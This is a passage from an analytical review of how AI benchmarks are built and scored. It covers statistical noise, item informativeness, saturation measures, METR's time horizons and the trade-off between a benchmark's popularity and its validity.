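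Asking a model each question several times reduces the noise from its inconsistent answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Running a 50-item benchmark repeatedly therefore can't fully substitute for adding questions.

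Leaderboards compare many models at once, which makes false differences more likely. Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 95% standard would produce an average of 1.8 false differences. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by 36, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.2 standard errors and multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the 36 comparisons.

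### Why more items do not remove bias

The earlier example of word problems copied from a homework website shows the limits of sample size. Model A, which had the website in its training data, scored 95% on the copied problems and 62% on new ones. Model C did not have it and scored 76% and 75%. The observed gap between them is

observed gap = true gap + difference in bias = −13 + 32 = 19 points

Increasing the number of copied problems from 1,000 to 100,000 would reduce the standard error of this gap from about 1.5 points to about 0.15 points. A would still appear to be 19 points better than C, so the larger benchmark would only make readers more confident in the wrong ranking.

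*The Benchmark Ceiling* makes the same distinction in its model of a score:

s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (from leaked answers, for example) and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, which that paper defines mainly by how well items separate the leading models. Raising B shrinks only the noise, so a benchmark can be highly valid in this sense and still rank models wrongly.

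### Which items tell models apart?

Items differ in how much they contribute to a comparison. Item response theory, introduced earlier, captures this with each item's difficulty b and its discrimination a (how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models). If difficulty is on the same scale as the model's ability θ, the chance of a right answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The information that an item gives about ability, as explained in the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, is

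I = a² × P(1 − P)

With discrimination a = 1, an item that a model gets right half the time gives 0.25 units of information, and one that it gets right 99% of the time gives about 0.01, so it takes about 25 of the easier items to match one of the harder ones. Very hard items are just as uninformative as very easy ones, because almost every model fails them. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

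Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, counted the informative items in a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation that twelve models answered. If k models get an item right, the item separates each of them from each of the other 12 − k, for a total of k(12 − k) pairs. An item separates 36 of the 66 possible pairs if six models get it right, 11 if eleven do, and none if all twelve do.

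| Models that got the item right | Items | Share of all separations |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 or none | 148 | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | about 13% |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | about 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 68.9% |

A third of the items therefore supplied over two-thirds of the evidence that distinguished the models. Pall had labelled each item easy, medium or hard by its number of reasoning steps, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. Designers may need trial runs to find the informative items, since the number of steps did not predict them well.

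The 148 unanimous items cancel out in a paired comparison, so they don't affect the ranking. But the 143 that every model got right are still evidence that all twelve models can do those tasks. A regulator might care more about that than about which model is best.

An item can also split the models evenly without measuring the right thing. If twelve models guessed at random on a true-or-false question, about half would be right and the item would look highly informative. Pall's own results show how much the models' ranking can depend on the grading method. Strict text matching and a small judge model graded the same answers, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.27. With only twelve models, the negative correlation could easily be chance, but it gives no evidence that the two methods agreed. The model that ranked last under strict matching tied for seventh under the judge.

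*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 benchmarks on how well they separate models. AIME 2024, a set of mathematics competition problems, scored far higher (0.74) than ARC's science questions (0.11). But the measure counts two models as different if they are more than two points apart, and each of AIME 2024's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so one lucky answer is enough to separate two models. AIME 2024 also agreed least with the other mathematics benchmarks on how models rank, at 0.52 compared with 0.70 to 0.76 for the rest, as one would expect from a noisy test.

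They also selected 35% of the items from these benchmarks, and the smaller sets ranked 14 models in nearly the same order as the full ones (a rank correlation of 0.93). Running only the selected items would cut the cost by nearly two-thirds. However, one of their measures penalises items on which a smaller model beats a larger one from the same family, so the selection may favour items that confirm the expected order. Scores also changed, with the largest Qwen3 model averaging 69% on the full benchmarks and 92% on the selected items. Such a selection can preserve a ranking, but its percentages no longer describe performance on the original range of tasks. Adaptive tests, which choose each item based on a model's earlier answers, are meant to achieve similar savings.

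### How many benchmarks have stopped separating the best models?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest study of saturation, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They reviewed 61 reports by major AI developers and collected the benchmarks that appeared in at least five. They then added some from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. The final set had 60 text-based benchmarks. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, origin and known faults.

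For each benchmark, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE_Δ = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five best models are tied, and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

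| Factor | What they found | What weakens the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The mean index was 0.51 for benchmarks up to two years old and 0.60 for those over five years old. | The trend was not significant on its own, though age was a consistent predictor in a joint analysis. |
| Test size | Larger benchmarks had a lower index. | The index itself contains the number of items. |
| Expert curation | Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. | Age differed significantly between the groups. |
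| Privacy | Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones. | Only four benchmarks were private. |
| Citations | Citations had no significant relation to the index after an adjustment for age. | The index covers only one point in time. |

Four private benchmarks are far too few to support Akhtar and colleagues' conclusion that secrecy does not prevent saturation. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%, so private benchmarks could saturate far less or far more often than public ones.

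The effect of size comes partly from the formula. Suppose two benchmarks have identical top scores, but one has four times as many items. The larger one's index is the square of the smaller one's, so if the smaller benchmark has an index of 0.7, the larger has 0.49 and falls outside the highly saturated group. The formula is reasonable, because more items make a given gap easier to detect, but the correlation cannot show that the best models are further apart on large benchmarks. The joint analysis explained 88% of the variation in the index, which is hard to interpret because size is both a predictor and used to calculate the index. A better test would compare the score gaps directly, or draw the same number of items from every benchmark.

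The formula also divides by the square root of n instead of n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate, but it treats a 500-item test as if it had 22 items. Their published examples allow a recalculation with the full number:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
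| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks keep the same saturation level, out of five, after this change, though their order changes little. The true noise probably lies between the two versions. The full count leaves out noise from related items, different running conditions and repeated runs, while both versions include some noise that pairing removes. The study is therefore better evidence of how the benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

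The index can also be high when models haven't mastered the task. The best models on LiveBench all scored about 79%, which could reflect a shared weakness, faulty items or similar training. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and reserve "saturation" for scores near a benchmark's ceiling, but the index doesn't distinguish the two.

### What can many benchmarks show together?

Convergent and discriminant evidence from several benchmarks can also support a capability claim. But larger language models tend to do better at everything, which can make every pair of tests look related. Desai and colleagues' correlations have the same problem.

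Kearns developed the structured capabilities model to deal with this. It estimates a few hidden capabilities from many scores in two steps:

capability k = wₖ × log(model size) + individual difference

score on test i = Σₖ Lᵢₖ × capability k + measurement error

The first step lets size influence each capability without determining it. In the second step, Lᵢₖ is the weight of capability k in test i, which should be large for tests of that capability and small for tests of others. Kearns first transformed the scores to account for guessing and for the fact that scores tend to rise with size along an S-shaped curve.

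The data were the results of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. The average correlation between parts was 0.64, or 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. A conventional analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. The new statistical model found three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest in tasks such as counting objects, the second in tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third in tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them.

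Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. But another version that used the transformed scores without size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation alone seems to have been enough to split the dominant factor. Adding size did give a better balance between fit and simplicity.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict results on a new task. For each of the 19 parts, Kearns fitted the predictions to the lower-scoring 80% of models and tested them on the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. A paired test on the published errors, which suits this design better than the test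 Kearns used, still gives a p-value of about 0.18.

All 19 parts were multiple-choice, so some of the agreement between them may come from the shared format, the problem that Campbell and Fiske described. Many models on such leaderboards are also closely related, so 4,395 of them may carry far less information than 4,395 independent models would. A better study would use several formats for each capability. Averaging many benchmarks cancels their separate errors but leaves the errors they share. Even with several formats, agreement between tests would not rule out a shortcut that works on every test of a capability.

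### What does scale cost?

Large benchmarks have become cheap because a program or a model can grade the answers and a model can write the questions. In Pall's study, a judge model small enough to run on a local computer graded 4,128 answers at no charge. The models in BenchBench, described earlier, wrote 16,669 questions.

Both kinds narrow what a benchmark tests. Automatic grading works best on short answers that are clearly right or wrong, which excludes much professional work. A judge model can grade more open-ended answers but makes mistakes. In Pall's study, two judge models graded the same 874 answers and agreed on 80% of them.

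There is less direct evidence about model-written questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier work that found such questions were repetitive, included few unusual cases and were prone to hidden patterns that other models can learn. In their own data, fully synthetic benchmarks were less saturated than others, but they were also newer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they last. If a model's questions resemble one another, as versions of a template do, thousands of them may add little information.

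Experts can grade longer and more open tasks than automatic tests can, but far fewer answers. The formulas above show when the smaller set is the better choice. Suppose an automatic test overstates a model's accuracy by eight points because of a shortcut. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a set of 25 unbiased, expertly graded items has a standard error of eight points. With more than 25 such items, the expert-graded estimate will be more accurate on average than the automatic one, even if the automatic test has a million items. In a comparison of two models, bias matters only as far as it differs between them, so the automatic test may still be better for ranking similar models.

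Judge models are an imperfect substitute for expert graders. Pall cites earlier research that found they tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model family.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that AI evaluation is increasingly limited by a shortage of expert judgement. As models improve, only items near the limit of their ability remain informative. Writing such items takes deep knowledge of a field, an understanding of how models fail and skill in designing tests, and few people have all three. On this view, ten thousand ordinary question writers cannot replace a hundred experts, because most of their questions would be too easy. The cost of each useful item would then rise faster and faster as models improved.

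The evidence for this is pay data on over 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. They earned an average of 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The extra pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This suggests that difficult evaluation work is expensive. But the data cover AI training as well as benchmark writing, and they don't track costs as models improve. The claim that costs will accelerate is an assumption of the paper's model.

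Informative items also don't always need an expert author. Humanity's First Exam separated two leading models by 29.4 points with questions that need no special knowledge. However, finding such questions by testing candidate questions on models brings back the selection problems of adversarial filtering. For long professional tasks, grading may be the harder limit, since someone has to recognise good work even when the task is easy to describe.

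## What makes a benchmark popular, and does popularity cost information?

A benchmark that needs expert graders will probably have few users, even if it measures a capability well. People who have built popular benchmarks recommend making them simple to understand and cheap to run, but some of their advice conflicts with what a benchmark needs to detect a capability.

### Advice from the makers of popular benchmarks

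*Successful language model evals* (Wei, 2024) calls a benchmark successful if breakthrough papers use it and researchers trust it. Its examples include MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Each became known partly because a prominent paper used it to show progress and readers could easily see why a good score mattered. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school maths problems, and anyone can understand what it means to solve those.

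Wei thinks most unsuccessful benchmarks make at least one of seven mistakes. They have too few items, contain too many errors, are too complex, are graded unreliably, test a task researchers don't care about, take too much work to run, or let models reach the ceiling too soon. HELM's first version had too many metrics and subsets, and Wei could not think of a great benchmark without a single-number score. BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, gave researchers plenty of information, but running it took two setups because some tasks used a model's probabilities and others used its written answers.

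Dan Hendrycks, who contributed to MMLU and MATH, and Thomas Woodside gave similar advice in a 2022 Center for AI Safety essay on metrics. They argue that a benchmark's qualities multiply, so one serious weakness can prevent it from having any impact. If impact were the product of six qualities rated from 0 to 1, a benchmark with 0.9 on all six would score 0.53, while one with five perfect ratings and a 0.1 would score only 0.1. They add that researchers are most likely to use benchmarks that others already use. An easy benchmark could therefore keep its lead over a better one that came later.

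| Advice | Source | Effect on validity |
|---|---|---|
| Report one headline number | Both | Strains it: the average can hide weak or missing skills. |
| Make the benchmark easy to run | Both | Supports it by letting more people repeat the result, but discourages long agent tasks. |
| Choose a task that researchers find meaningful | Wei | Mixed: the score matters to people, but they may read too much into it. |
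| Avoid human grading | Hendrycks and Woodside | Strains it: much open-ended work has no automatic grader. |
| Update rarely | Hendrycks and Woodside | Strains it: scores stay comparable, but developers have longer to train for the test. |
| Start with low scores and drop the parts that models have solved | Hendrycks and Woodside | Mixed: this delays saturation, but can remove whole skills. |
| Include enough items | Both | Supports it by reducing noise. |
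| Make the grading extremely accurate | Wei | Supports it by reducing both false credit and misses. |
| Include many sources of variety | Hendrycks and Woodside | Supports it by making a single learned procedure less useful. |
| Keep a private test set beside the public one | Wei | Supports it: a gap between the two scores can reveal contamination. |

If two models disagree on 10% of the items, a gap of about two points between them is statistically significant with Wei's minimum of 1,000 items. Hendrycks and Woodside want researchers to be able to detect a one-point gain reliably. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 7,800 items, so their suggestion of "a few thousand" is a little low.

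Accurate grading also helps both adoption and validity. Researchers who disagree with how their own model was graded may quickly reject the whole benchmark. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, when GPT-4 became good enough that an answer marked wrong was more likely due to an error in the reference answer than a mistake by the model.

The conflict is clearest over human grading. Hendrycks and Woodside object to its cost, and also think that designers who rely on human judgement lack a clear idea of what good performance is. The second objection seems too strong, because two experienced lawyers might agree on which of two contracts protects a client better even if neither could write a program to decide.

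BIG-Bench Hard, which Wei also created, includes tasks such as recommending films and closing brackets correctly. These tasks were difficult and scores on them rose steadily with model size, but Wei found that success on them supported no substantial conclusion about a model's intelligence. Researchers care more about language understanding, exams and mathematics. This preference for meaningful tasks has a subtler drawback, because a familiar exam makes it easy to draw a conclusion that its items can't support, as when people treat GSM8K as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

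Both essays draw on experience, and neither compares a full set of popular benchmarks with a full set of neglected ones. Some of the successes may owe more to promotion than to design. Wei recommends offering to run the benchmark on other people's models and winning over managers, who can ask their teams to use it. Popularity also depends on the subject. Wei's benchmark of microscope images of diseased tissue gained only 40 citations and attracted no interest outside medical image analysis, but this limited uptake is weak evidence of how well it measures.

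### What does a single number hide?

Suppose a science benchmark has 700 questions on biology and 100 each on chemistry, physics and geography. Model A gets 95% right in biology and 50% in each of the other subjects. Model B gets 80% in all four. A wins overall, with 81.5% to B's 80%. If each subject counted equally, B would win by 80% to about 61%.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for this problem in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models from five families. They found that biology dominates other subjects, such as physics and geography, in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A model that is good at biology can therefore look good at science in general.

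They measured the problem with a statistic called Harmony. For each model, a clustering method first sorts the items into groups, putting two items together if the model assigns similar probabilities to possible words when answering them. Let aᵢ be the model's accuracy on group i, wᵢ the group's share of the items and μ the overall accuracy. For k groups, Harmony H is

Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

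pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

The first line gives a group less weight the further its accuracy is from the average. The constant b sets how fast that weight falls. H is 1 if the weights pᵢ are all equal, and approaches 0 if one group has nearly all the weight.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed items that closely resembled others. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony, which suggests that repeated material had affected the original scores. But they removed at least 5% of the items from every benchmark and up to half from those with the lowest Harmony, so some of the larger changes may be due to removing more items.

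Harmony can also miss the gaps it is supposed to reveal. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, so its 70% average describes neither. If these were the only two groups and had the same number of items, both would be 20 points from the average and get the same weight, so H would be a perfect 1.

Adding more groups doesn't solve this, because b usually grows with the spread of the accuracies. Three equal groups with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% give an H of about 0.98, as do three with accuracies of 72%, 70% and 68%. Harmony is better at detecting groups of unequal size than at showing how far a model's skills differ, so a reader who wants to know about plant biology still needs the plant biology score.

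An average score can also leave a model designer's main idea untested. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which describes a language model enlarged in stages during training, argues that making a model wider adds knowledge and making it deeper strengthens reasoning. In one experiment, greater depth raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 4.8 points, and greater width raised it by 0.7. These averages help in choosing between the two methods, but separate scores for knowledge and reasoning would be needed to show whether each method improved the ability it was supposed to. The paper also reports that its model has roughly eight times the "intelligence per compute" of the next best one, a figure that depends on which benchmarks represent intelligence.

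### A score in human hours

METR, a research nonprofit, made its results easier to grasp by expressing them in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes.

METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

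1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's probability of success, p:

   log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

4. The horizon is the length at which p is 50%, which is t = 2^(α/β) minutes.

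For instance, if α is 4 and β is 1, the horizon is 16 minutes, and the agent has about a 12% chance of completing a task that takes a person 64 minutes.

The unit helped the results spread far beyond AI research. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recount that the New York Times called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared its plot of horizons over time to Moore's law. The plot also encouraged calls to slow AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders. A rival measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks but is harder to interpret because it has no everyday unit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls its approach the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive.

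The same familiarity leads people to misread the number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work unsupervised, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that an agent can do half of all two-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while much real work depends on knowing a project's history and dealing with other people. METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

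### How well do the hours measure ability?

A horizon also looks more precise than it is. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The intervals are wide because long tasks are scarce. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' progress in 2025 was at task lengths of one to four hours, a range with just 14 tasks. If those tasks were independent, a 50% success rate would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that the benchmark can't distinguish some models whose abilities obviously differ. A commenter on that post explained that METR couldn't simply add more tasks because even the incomplete set of human completion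 times had taken several researcher-years to collect.

METR accepts much of this criticism. In the January note, one of the method's main authors advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, and considers the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months, more important than any model's exact horizon. Comparisons between models are slightly more precise than their separate intervals suggest, though, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

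Outside analysis mostly supports that reply. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors remains untested. If it did, those tasks would seem too short, and the doubling time could change too.

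The choice of tasks and the statistical method also affect the result. In January, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating (METR, 2026). In March, it reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier ones (METR, 2026).

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian question this assumption. They fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

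Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each system an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, those scores almost matched METR's published horizons. They came closer than the horizons from the pair's own flexible curve. METR's plot therefore seems to track ability on these tasks well, while the conversion into hours, which made the plot popular, is the weaker part. Nguyen and Fithian checked only some aspects of validity. They assumed, for example, that the tasks represent the capability people care about.

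*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges that assumption. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because it uses extrapolations from another index instead of METR's direct measurements. A large gap is still plausible, because METR has found that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

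METR began to address the problem in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. To find these weaknesses, METR had to use the human judgement that Hendrycks and Woodside advise designers to avoid.

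### Do popular benchmarks measure worse?

A conflict between popularity and validity is plausible, but researchers have hardly measured it. They would need to measure, for many benchmarks, both how widely people use each one and how well it distinguishes the capability from shortcuts. Existing studies measure popularity reasonably well but quality only indirectly.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, have the largest sample. They took developers' reported scores for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and kept 158 benchmarks with results for at least three models. Each benchmark's index combines three parts:

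index = 0.3263 × separation + 0.3574 × headroom + 0.3163 × adoption

Separation measures how much models' scores differ. Headroom measures how far the scores are from the ceiling, adjusted for how fast they are rising. Adoption is the square root of the share of models that report a score, with stronger models weighted more heavily. The square root keeps the most popular benchmarks from dominating. Because adoption makes up almost a third of the index, a high index value can't show that popular benchmarks are healthier.

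Dividing the other two parts by their combined weight gives the index without adoption. The last column of the table shows the result for six of the published examples.

| Benchmark | Models with scores | Published rank of 158 | Published index | Index without adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| SimpleQA | 27 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| ZeroBench | 6 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
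| AIME 2025 | 61 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 57 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 140 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

When adoption is excluded, ZeroBench overtakes Humanity's Last Exam, and AIME 2025 loses much of its advantage. The paper reports adoption, separation and headroom for ten benchmarks. Across these, adoption has a correlation of about 0.49 with separation and almost none with headroom, so there is no sign that popular benchmarks separate models less well. But ten benchmarks are too few to establish a relationship, and the 95% interval for the correlation with separation runs from about −0.20 to 0.86.

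Separation is also a weak measure of quality here. Half of it depends on how many pairs of models differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed score range, a threshold that ignores the number of items. If four models scored 90%, 91%, 92% and 93%, the range would be three points and any gap above 0.06 points would count, even on a test with 100 items. HumanEval, with scores for only four models, gets a perfect 1.0 on this part. Scores can also differ widely because some models have memorised the answers.

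In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) assessed popularity and quality separately. They studied 31 benchmarks for three safety problems: hidden instructions that hijack a model, prompts that bypass its safeguards, and false statements presented as fact. Two researchers tried to run each benchmark's published code, allowing up to four hours for setup and repairs. Only 39% of the code repositories worked without changes, and 16% had flawless installation guides.

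The study measured adoption by citations. Benchmarks from more prominent authors had more citations, and so did benchmarks whose code ran without changes. Standard scores for code quality, such as maintainability, were not significantly related to either citations or author prominence. Researchers thus seem to reward code that works immediately, as Wei would expect, but not code that is well written. With only 31 benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, and some researchers may cite a benchmark without using it.

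Code that runs without repairs helps validity by keeping the test the same across papers. Some of the benchmarks relied on an OpenAI software library without specifying a version, so their programs could fail after a major update to the library. Users then had to find their own repairs, and two papers using the same benchmark might report scores from slightly different tests. But working, well-written code can still run a test that models can pass by using shortcuts, and Chu and colleagues did not examine whether the benchmarks measured the safety problems they named.

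The earlier finding that citations had no significant relation to saturation has the same limit, because a benchmark can be far from saturated and still give credit for something other than the capability it claims to measure. None of these studies measures discriminative validity, so none can show whether popularity reduces it.

In a robotics study by Jiang and colleagues, LIBERO was the most widely reported of the five benchmarks examined, and it was also the one on which their small policy without language came closest to the best results. LIBERO may have become popular because it was easy, or researchers may have learned to exploit it because it was popular, and five benchmarks are too few to tell which. Audits are also more likely to target popular benchmarks, so published flaws probably make them look worse than they are, compared with neglected ones.

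A better study would draw benchmarks at random from several levels of popularity and run the same controls on each, such as new items, partial inputs and agents that do nothing. Researchers could then compare the size of each benchmark's flaws with its number of users. Tracking the same benchmarks over several years would help show whether the flaws came before or after the popularity.

### Can a benchmark redefine the capability?

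Kalaitzidis goes further and argues that selecting benchmarks for legibility eventually changes what people mean by the capability. In this account, researchers first have to turn a broad idea into something a test can record. They then assume that success on the test carries over to the broad idea, so developers build systems to raise the score. As those systems improve, people come to treat success on the test as the meaning of the capability, and designers base the next test on that narrower meaning.

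Suppose a company wants a helpful customer service agent and measures the share of conversations that end without a complaint. Developers find that an agent can raise this share by making complaints hard to file. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The score improves while helpfulness does not, but managers who remember what they meant by helpfulness can still notice the difference. In the situation Kalaitzidis describes, the company has by then come to define a helpful agent as one that gets few complaints, so nobody looks for a problem because the score agrees with the definition.

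Kalaitzidis calls this narrowing a "lossy compression" of the concept. The benchmark and the research programme both keep the parts that are easy to test and drop the rest. The field then reaches a limit that researchers don't notice, because their own tests show steady progress. They respond to the remaining failures with more data and longer training, although on this account the problem is their idea of the capability.

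Wei also thinks that benchmarks direct research, but sees this as a reason to invest in good ones. Wei calls them "the objective function for AI researchers" and argues that choosing which benchmark to improve is one of a team leader's main tasks. METR's January note adds that developers can use any automatically graded task for training. This favours skills that can be tested with clear answers, such as coding and mathematics, over skills such as choosing a promising research question. However, developers might have concentrated on tasks with checkable answers even without popular benchmarks, because the training method itself needs a signal of success.

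There is less evidence for the claim that definitions change. Kalaitzidis's worked example is a single proposal about autonomous learning, so it can show a mismatch between a claim and its tests but not a trend across a field. Researchers could look for the trend by comparing how papers defined a capability before and after a benchmark for it became popular. If Kalaitzidis is right, the later definitions should resemble the benchmark's tasks more closely, and this shift should be larger than any shift for similar capabilities without a dominant benchmark.

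Current evidence suggests that popular benchmarks have not fully settled what their terms mean. Bean and colleagues' review found that almost half of the definitions in benchmark papers were contested. METR's staff could recognise that models' evaluation designs were not useful even as the same models improved on automatically graded tasks, so they still had an idea of research ability that was independent of those tasks. Such an idea would be harder to keep if nobody did the work without AI, or if the only people judging the work had learned the field from its benchmarks.

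### What an imperfect popular benchmark is good for

The simplest defence of popular benchmarks is that nobody learns anything from an unused one. If ten developers report results on the same test, readers can compare 45 pairs of models, but they may not be able to compare any if each developer uses its own, better test. Wide use also exposes problems. OpenAI and other researchers audited the SWE-bench family so closely because so many people relied on its scores.

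This defence works only if a flawed benchmark's comparisons are still informative. If memorised answers put a weaker model first, wider adoption misleads more people about which model is better.

Koyejo argues that a benchmark may be a good compass, showing developers which of two models is better, without being a good certificate that a model is good enough for a particular use. The rebuilt ImageNet test showed that scores can mislead about how well models perform and still rank them correctly. METR defends its trend with the same kind of argument, since errors that shift every horizon by a similar factor leave the doubling time almost unchanged.

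A ranking can still be wrong when some developers train for the test more than others. Popularity probably makes this more likely, because developers have more reason to train for a well-known test, and they will not all do so equally.

The defence also holds better for some users than for others. Koyejo cites interviews in which both researchers and companies said they used benchmarks to compare models. Academic researchers thought public benchmarks were suitable for tracking progress, while people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for important decisions. A developer who trusts a misleading comparison may waste a training run. When a company releases a system because it passed an unsuitable test, the people harmed usually had no say in choosing the test.

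Companies can reduce that risk by trying a system with a few users before committing to it. Koyejo points out that regulators often can't do this, because they must either act after the fact or demand standard evidence in advance. Regulators therefore have the most use for a public test that everyone can understand and repeat, but they also need its pass mark to be meaningful. Once a company needs a certain score to be allowed to sell its model, it has a stronger reason to find the easiest way to reach that score.

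## Can a benchmark be easy to understand and still informative?

A benchmark can report a simple headline score and still rely on other evidence. Designers can keep the items private, compare several sets of items, or publish the headline score only when the benchmark passes control tests. Each of these steps makes some part of the benchmark harder to check, run or explain.

### Private items with a public design

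In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the method of combining item scores. The design is the capability to be measured and the evidence that the scores reflect it. They recommend keeping the content private so that developers can't train on it, and publishing the design so that outsiders can judge what the scores mean.

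The main precedent for keeping a benchmark's questions secret is the SAT, an American university admissions test. Its makers keep current questions secret but publish the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Secrecy is harder to maintain for AI benchmarks. A student remembers only a few questions, but AI testers have to send all of them to the companies that run the models, as happened with GSM1k. Designers therefore have to keep replacing the questions.

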